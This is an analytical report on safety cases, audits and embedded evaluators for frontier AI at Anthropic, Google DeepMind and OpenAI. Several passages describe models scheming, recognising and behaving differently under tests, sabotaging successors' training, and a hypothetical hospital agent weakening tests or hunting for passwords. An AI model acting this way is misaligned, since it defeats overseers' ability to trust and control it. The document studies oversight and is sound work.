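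Google added a lower set of thresholds to the framework in April 2026, and models that reach only these need a risk assessment but no safety case. The framework also lets Google consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. Even if that is true, it does not show that the model is safe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new thresholds but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

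Anthropic has moved away from a firm duty to make the case for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Later versions drew on safety case methods. Until February 2026, the policy required an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had practised the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

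The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still asks developers of dangerous models for a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. However, if Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it had a strong argument or lost its lead.

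Anthropic requires itself to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, nevertheless looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The claim that they have no unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment has four supporting claims, which concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong,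 including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review of any report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the August report's section on automated research. METR saw the unredacted text and thought the public version understated how much AI progress had sped up. It calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the doubling that helps define Anthropic's threshold.

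In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement made outside review mandatory for the next report.

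### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where Kelly wrote his thesis on GSN. They support the use of safety cases for frontier AI, but argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. They reconstruct the reasoning of the 2024 papers as follows:

1. Fact: Other industries have used safety cases for systems whose failure can kill people.
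2. Premise: Those industries offer techniques that AI developers can usefully adopt.
3. Conclusion: AI developers should use safety cases.
4. Condition: If developers adopt none of the relevant techniques, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

Traditional safety engineers start a safety case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service, whereas Clymer and colleagues concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model. Aircraft manufacturers test how engines cope with bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe mainly because engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, so passing tests is only part of the argument for its safety. A lab that tests a finished model and finds nothing dangerous has a similarly incomplete case. A fuller one would cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data or whether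 to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

Feakins and colleagues give several other examples:

- The cyberattack template supports one claim, that a system "poses no risk" of a novel attack, directly with evidence. It lacks the argument that should connect the two. The surgery would make the same mistake if it presented its test on 3,000 messages as proof that patients were safe.
- Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful arguments into hard standards, which would remove the flexibility that is a main reason for using safety cases.
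- They also suggested reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, next to each safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases.
- Hilton and colleagues implied that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think culture matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.
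- Clymer and colleagues counted only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. That leaves out lesser harms from the same faults, such as a model that flatters users and reinforces their biases.

The ministry's rejection of risk cases does not show that they would fail for AI, and an opposing argument could be a useful check on a company that writes its own safety case. The complaint about timing is more serious, because a company that starts its safety case after training has already made many of the decisions that determine how the model behaves.

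Even so, the critique shows that the record of other industries supports AI safety cases less than their advocates imply, but not that it gives them no support. The condition applies only if AI developers adopt none of the relevant techniques, and they have adopted some, including structured claims and the tracing of failures.

The critique also refers to earlier versions of the labs' policies. Anthropic's August report includes evidence from development, in the form of a claim about how the company trained its current models. Anthropic also reports on a regular schedule instead of at each release. Google checks models at several stages and updates its safety cases after release, but it requires a case only once a model reaches a critical level. The complaint about timing therefore fits Google's policy better than Anthropic's.

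### York's own case study

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a case sketched in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that goal, the case addresses two dangers. The model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each danger, the case lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each branch ends in evidence.

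They also explain how a developer should deal with a danger it can't remove. A model may learn about weapons from its training data, and there is too much data to remove every reference. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then train it further to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk will remain, and a named person, the "risk owner", must accept it or pay for more precautions. The risk owner may also have to accept side effects, since training on people's preferences can make a model more likely to flatter them.

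Naming a risk owner would make some published results more useful. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this kind of training reduced a model's scheming rate from over 10% to under 1%. At a rate of 1%, a model would still scheme about 100 times in 10,000 comparable tasks. Under York's approach, someone at the company would have to decide in writing whether that was acceptable.

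The sketch draws its evidence from published research on various models, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Its top goal also covers only catastrophes, a restriction that Feakins and colleagues criticise in others.

The York researchers are less convincing on extinction. Engineers usually calculate risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If the severity is infinite, any nonzero probability makes the risk infinite, and no safety case could succeed. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem because a developer can stop adding precautions once their cost becomes grossly disproportionate. But no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss, so somebody would still have to put a finite value on the harm or set a probability that society will tolerate.

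### Paper safety and Greenblatt's objection

Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm what it already believes. The best-known example is the RAF Nimrod XV230, which had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

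Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expects the same problem at AI labs. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025), he argued that people who have to show a model is safe will start to think like its advocates. He thought the pressure would be worse because the company would probably go ahead even without a good case, and would want to look as responsible as possible. He preferred a risk report that collects the best evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employee interviews. Independent experts would review it and comment on anything the company had removed.

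Greenblatt also considered the main argument against his proposal, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about new models is often thin, and a company can avoid looking for signs of danger. Thin evidence is a reason to stop if the company has to demonstrate safety, but a reason to continue if others have to demonstrate danger. Greenblatt agreed that developers should bear the burden, but doubted that a weak safety case would provoke strong action. He was willing to include a safety case within a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

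A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that the new name would change much, since anyone inclined to leave out a danger could do so in either document. The concern has some merit, because the same company would usually control both. But the format still matters to reviewers, who can more easily notice an empty section on incidents than an incident missing from an argument for safety.

Some evidence also suggests that safety cases can improve people's thinking. One expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* had concluded that developers should use a variety of AI models that do not share the same faults, and would not have considered this without thinking about a comprehensive safety case. This is only one person's experience, and a researcher who is free to find problems is in a different position from an employee preparing a case for a release next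 week.

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version of the method and echoes an old debate in their own field. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, much as he wants. But the Nimrod case came from a field that had all the traditional methods, and they did not prevent paper safety. A better method therefore needs reviewers with the skill and independence to challenge the result.

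### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) reports the findings of an external review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

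Google DeepMind had argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so Google DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and the decision to publish it, which had made their criticism possible.

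The reviewers found the first step weak. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

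CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. They had to write their own definition because Google DeepMind's case contained none.

The safety case omitted other important details. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether the system included tools and long-term memory. The reviewers found no hazard analysis, although Google DeepMind may have had an unpublished one. The case also did not explain which new behaviour would invalidate it, even though developers have commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities it assumed the model lacked.

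The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. Their criticism came too late to affect that decision, since the model had been publicly available for about a year.

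## How certifiers, AI labs and alignment researchers judge safety

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to define severe harm themselves before they could judge the case. People who work on AI safety often lack common ground such as a shared definition of severe harm, partly because they learned to judge safety in different fields. Certifiers, and the safety engineers whose methods they use, come mostly from industries such as aviation, energy and medical devices, and many of their methods are older than the AI labs and alignment research.

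These groups overlap, and people within each disagree. Dario Amodei, whose 2016 paper supplied examples for IEEE's superintelligence chapter, now runs Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer with a background in nuclear power, led a safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the best-known safety engineers, distrusts failure probabilities of the kind aviation regulators set as targets. She has also warned that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports their case.

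### An agent that changes a hospital's software

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to maintain the software its doctors use to order medicines. The agent runs on a general-purpose model from an AI lab. It reads complaints from staff, writes a fix, tests it and installs it overnight, and it makes about 40 changes a week. The three groups would approach it in roughly these ways:

| | Certifiers and safety engineers | AI labs | Alignment researchers |
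|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Harm to a patient, or a state that could lead to it, even if every part works as specified | Poor results in the lab's tests, or a capability above a danger threshold in its policy | Pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend, even if no harm has followed yet |
| What evidence is enough | Hazard analysis, with tests and records for each requirement | Test results and a judgement about the remaining risk | No agreed amount; attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and study of the model's internals |
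| Who checks | A regulator or other authorised body | Mostly the lab's own staff, increasingly with invited outsiders | Other researchers, often informally |
| When safety work happens | From the first design until retirement | Mainly during training and before release, with monitoring afterwards | During training and internal use as well as before release |
| How fast the rules change | Over years | Over months | Few fixed rules; methods change as research advances |
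| Might the system behave differently under test? | Usually assumed not | A known problem that some labs test for and report | A central concern |

A safety engineer would begin with how patients could be harmed. Doctors might complain that the software repeats the same warnings all day, so the agent changes it to show each warning once a day, as they asked. One afternoon, a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys are failing, which makes the usual dose of a drug dangerous. No part of the system has broken, but the software does not repeat its warning about the drug because it has already shown it that day. To find this hazard before release, the engineer would study how doctors rely on the warnings, and might not let the agent change any warning without a pharmacist's approval.

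The lab would ask how well the model writes software, whether it stays within its permissions, and whether an attacker could trick it into leaking patient records. The lab would probably leave the question about kidneys to the hospital, which knows how its doctors work.

An alignment researcher would want to know what the agent does when honest work is harder than cheating. If a fix keeps failing a test, the agent could improve the fix or weaken the test. If it needs access to another system, it could ask for permission or search for a password. The researcher would also ask whether the agent makes the same choices when it believes nobody is checking.

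The groups would even read the same test result differently. Say the lab gives the agent 2,000 realistic tasks and finds no dangerous change. With 95% confidence, the true rate of dangerous changes is then below about 3 in 2,000. Over a year, that still allows for:

> 40 changes × 52 weeks × (3 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 3 dangerous changes

A lab might reasonably call 2,000 clean results excellent. A safety engineer would point out that they are compatible with as many as three dangerous changes a year, and that this limit holds only if the test tasks resemble the hospital's real ones. An alignment researcher would also question the sample size. If the agent identifies 99% of the tasks as tests and behaves well on all of those, only the other 20 runs show how it behaves on tasks it treats as real work. Twenty clean runs rule out only rates above about 14%, or nearly 300 dangerous changes a year.

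### When every part works

The overlooked kidney result is the kind of accident that Leveson described in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and that accidents often come from interactions between parts that are all working. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its designers had specified, and probably shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. More reliable legs or fewer coding errors would not have prevented the loss.

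Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argued that technical choices about the model are not enough to make an AI system safe, and that the hazard analysis must also cover the setting, the people affected and the institutions around them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Dobbe compared real incidents with the categories in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They found the categories useful but too narrow to explain how systems and their safeguards fail in practice. The hospital accident is an example of this gap, because the agent did what the doctors wanted.

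In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf similarly distinguished alignment from safety, because an aligned system does what its developers intend, and their intention may be harmful. Khlaaf also proposed that developers define an operational design domain for AI systems, as carmakers do for automated driving. Without one, an assessor has no fixed set of conditions in which to look for hazards.

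This is a strong argument against certifying a general-purpose model on its own, since nobody can list the hazards of a product with no stated use. It doesn't rule out certifying the hospital's agent, which has a stated use. But keeping that certificate valid is difficult, because the hospital has to check whether its hazard analysis still applies each time the lab updates the model, and it may know very little about what the lab changed.

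### Systems that may adapt to their tests

Hazard analysis also works best when engineers know what each component can do. Developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it, and the model, unlike a pressure valve, may behave differently if it detects a test.

Certifiers faced a similar problem in 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engines more cleanly during them. The agency then told carmakers that it would also test cars under ordinary driving conditions. People at Volkswagen had written the software, so investigators could look for the instructions and for whoever had approved them. An AI model, however, may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may contain no readable instruction to find.

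Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The model may recognise the test. It may also do serious damage while the lab is still using it internally, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. And many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every place where it runs. The last reason is close to Leveson's view, although Apollo works mainly on deception by models. Apollo also points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model.

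Alignment researchers have few reliable measurements to offer instead, which weakens their case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, described the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore worried that people were talking about "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies before the science could support it. A certifier could accept all of this and still conclude that the hospital should wait. In aviation, a critical system is normally not allowed on an aircraft unless there is an accepted way to show that it is safe.

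### Standards that arrive late

AI labs have a good argument that standards take too long to develop. IEEE took seven years to publish its standard on fail-safe design, and the aviation committee has worked for about as long on a standard for neural networks that do not change in service. Labs release new models within months, and the pace seems to be increasing. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

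Tests can become outdated as quickly as standards. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether its models could automate research, the models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work. If a committee had written those tests into a standard two years earlier, it would no longer have distinguished one new model from another. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* indicates that Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff for its assessment. In its original review of Anthropic's report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. An aviation regulator would also be unlikely to accept a survey of the manufacturer's own engineers as the main evidence.

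A standard does not have to name particular tests, though. UL 4600 requires a company to make its own argument that its product is safe and to keep checking its assumptions, and requirements like these would apply equally well to next year's model. Labs also have some control over their pace. Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, to improve safety.

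Labs can also argue that they understand their models better than any outside body does. Some of what they know could help attackers or competitors, so they cannot publish it for others to check. This is a good reason to have inspectors work inside the company under confidentiality rules, but a poor one for letting the company do all the checking itself.

### Navaie's comparison

Alignment researchers often ask for the standards of evidence used in aviation and nuclear power, but their own papers may not meet them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) compares the habits of mainstream AI research with what alignment research needs, using safety engineering as one of its models. Mainstream researchers usually try to show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show what it will not do and put a limit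 on the worst outcome. Even when a system scores 99.9%, which may satisfy mainstream researchers, alignment researchers need to examine the remaining 0.1%.

Navaie took from aviation the principle that the evidence for a claim should be stronger when the potential harm is more severe and harder to reverse. He did not propose that alignment researchers adopt aviation's target for catastrophic failures, because they lack the accident records and well-defined types of failure needed to make such a number meaningful. His proposed code for researchers has eight principles. One would require at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim, and another would require researchers to keep an up-to-date register of uncertainties. The code would make research easier to check, but would not certify any AI system as safe.

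As a first test of whether these gaps exist in practice, Navaie looked for five features in ten alignment papers:

| Feature | Papers with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results for worst-case or adversarial conditions | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
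| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The interval shows how far this finding stretches. If none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit under Navaie's method is:

> 1.96² ÷ (*n* + 1.96²), which is 28% for *n* = 10 and 11% for *n* = 30

The pilot is weak evidence for Navaie's conclusion that independent verification cannot be common across alignment research. Navaie coded every paper alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have reached the same results, and the interval does not account for coding errors. The four papers that reported worst-case results were the three on safety testing and the one on robustness, which is about adversarial conditions, so a different mix of topics would have changed that figure. Navaie acknowledged that the sample was small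 and the coding unchecked. A study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

A paper that announces a new result can also rarely meet the verification measure, because other researchers have not yet had time to attempt a replication it could cite. Some of the ten results may have been independently checked later. Navaie also did not code a comparison group, such as papers on aircraft software, so the figures cannot show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than people in other fields do. His finding that nine of the ten discussed their uncertainties is more favourable to the field, although his criterion was easy to meet.

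### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

Some people are trying to combine certifiers' independence with the labs' inside knowledge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts get secure access to confidential information, check companies' safety claims, and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation as well as individual models. Auditors would examine how a lab uses its models internally, how it protects them from theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. Leveson and Dobbe have long argued for a similarly broad view.

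The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the best of current practice and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked, so a high-assurance audit could still find serious problems at a lab.

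Certificates would also expire much sooner than in traditional industries. An IEEE standard normally stays active for ten years, but Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit finding could become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if they no longer held. For the hospital's agent, a model update alone might invalidate a finding.

To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of listed companies in the United States.

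The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and the AI testing group Transluce. Another contributor is from UL Solutions, the UL group's testing and certification company, so the two traditions have at least begun to work together. Several of these organisations could gain work or funding if labs had to commission audits. This possible conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to make the oversight body independent of the auditors as well.

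### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has opened itself to outside evaluators more than its competitors have. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

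METR's earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. It did not use that right or ask for any redactions. But readers who learn that a company could have blocked a review have reason to wonder whether it blocked others.

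In its first detailed assessment under the new approach, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the team could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

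In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Publishing this disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than any promise in a contract. But outsiders cannot check who was right, because they have not seen the main evidence. Cotra worried that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

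Manufacturers in other industries also keep much of their evidence secret. Airline passengers, for example, cannot read the test records behind an aircraft's approval. But the FAA publishes the rules the aircraft has to meet, while METR and Anthropic are still working out how to measure the risk they are judging.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gave a much harsher assessment in September, before Anthropic announced the final terms. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replied that METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic could not take away, and social ties to people at AI labs that might disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has disclosed such ties and shares a building with some lab employees. The point about authority is the strongest of the three, because bank supervisors have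 government backing and METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

Funding is another open problem. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A business with that much at stake has a reason to keep the relationship going, even if its evaluators are honest. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

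### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
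- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Alignment researchers have wanted outsiders to investigate these questions, and three of the assessors will examine training or internal use, not just a finished product. But the conditions are restrictive. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the access in its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

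Evaluators have started to write standards for their own work without waiting for an engineering society to do so. Transluce, for example, will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It is not taking payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests the company refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the project's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the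 refusal.

This last rule could matter a great deal for an assessment of safety culture. Accident investigators often learn that people routinely skip a check from a technician's remark, and there may be no document that records it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx objected that the assessors could talk freely only to approved employees, if at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluations did not yet exist, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

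Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's work looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That work may make the models safer, but improving a company's product is a different job from judging it. Certification bodies in other industries usually keep consulting separate from certification for this reason.

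On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the first pilot. As a result, Apollo might not be able to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so. A certifier who could not examine the necessary evidence would normally withhold the certificate, but Apollo does not issue one, so its main remedy is to tell the public that it could not reach a conclusion.

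### When a lab tests its own model

No outside assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI has an announced power to stop a release, so the lab makes that decision. For example, the lab behind the hospital's agent might cancel the release of a new model after its own alignment tests show that the model deceives users more often than the old one and acts outside its authorised tasks.

That decision would benefit the hospital, because an agent that exceeds its authorised tasks could be dangerous even if it writes excellent software. The tests would also have put alignment research to practical use, since deception is one of the problems alignment researchers look for.

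But a lab that sets the standard, runs the tests and decides whether to release a model could lower the standard or release a model that fails to meet it. If the lab released a revised model two months later, a certifier would want to know what the lab had changed and whether it had used the same tests to guide training. If it had, a better score would be weaker evidence that the lab had fixed the underlying problem.

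### Which parts of certification are present

Independent certification normally combines published requirements, an assessor with no stake in the result, a public finding, and someone with the power to refuse approval. The recent arrangements have different parts of this:

| | Requirements | Independence | Public finding | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing, as proposed | Company policies, regulations and industry practice | Rules on payment, conflicts of interest and job changes | A summary or redacted report | None for the auditor itself |
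| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's own thresholds and claims | No payment to METR for its first assessment; Anthropic can redact | Yes, with much of the evidence missing | None announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A separate scope for each | Varies; OpenAI controls access and can redact | Planned | None announced |
| A lab's tests of its own model | The lab's own standards | None | Whatever the lab chooses to publish | Yes, held by the lab |

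Traditional certification does not always work as described either. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, and Boeing staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The agency still had the authority to ground the aircraft, and used it after the two crashes.

Brundage and colleagues suggested that insurers and public buyers could give audits more force by requiring them. A hospital could likewise refuse to buy an agent from a lab without a recent audit. It would still have to commission separate work to find out whether the agent is safe with the hospital's own medicines, software and doctors, because the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are examining how the labs train, test and use their models.

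## How far the societies' norms reached laws and AI companies

A hospital could ask an AI lab for more than a recent audit by writing a society's standard into the purchase contract. A government could go further and write the standard into law, as Ohio did with ASME's boiler code. Either step would give the standard a force that it does not get from a mention in a policy paper. Claims about a society's influence are therefore easier to judge if they specify one of four grades:

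| Grade | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | A government or company mentions the document | The text that mentions it |
| Adopted | An organisation commits itself to following the document, or takes over its content | A public commitment or certificate, or matching text with a record of where it came from |
| Required | A law or contract makes the document binding, or gives a legal advantage to those who follow it | The legal text and the date from which it applies |
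| Changes what is built | A product or practice differs because of the document | Design records from before and after, or a comparison with makers who did not use it |

A document can skip grades, since a developer might redesign a product after reading a draft that no government ever cites. A law can also leave products unchanged because it requires something every company already does. Each claim of influence therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. For example, US regulators used SAE's levels of driving automation in 2016, but the federal road safety agency had issued its own numbered scale in 2013. Without SAE, it would probably have kept that scale or used a similar one.

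### Ethically Aligned Design in the OECD and EU principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019. According to the OECD, one of its committees agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group on the subject, and the drafting took input from "a broad range of sources". IEEE had released the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* five months before the committee's decision, early enough to have influenced the principles.

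Both *Ethically Aligned Design* and the OECD's AI principles include human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability. The OECD had published its own index of well-being since 2011, so it did not need to learn that idea from IEEE. The other three were common in statements on AI ethics at the time, so the overlap is weak evidence that one text shaped the other. The OECD now cites *Ethically Aligned Design* in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, with a description by IEEE, but the catalogue is newer than the principles.

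The path from the societies' norms to law is easier to trace in the EU. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group built partly on a 2018 comparison of six sets of principles by a project called AI4People, and one of the six came from IEEE's second draft. The guidelines also name IEEE's 7000 series as an example of standards that could help. The preamble of the EU's AI Act later referred to the guidelines, which connects IEEE's draft to the law, though only weakly. If IEEE had published nothing, AI4People would still have had five other sets of principles with much the same content.

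### Eight IEEE documents against the AI Act

The Commission examined IEEE's work much more closely after it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that schools or employers use to make decisions about people. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared eight IEEE documents with the draft law. The eight were IEEE 7000, drafts of 7001 and 7003, a recommended practice on well-being (IEEE 7010), a standard for evaluating deep learning, and three sets of criteria from the programme that became CertifAIEd.

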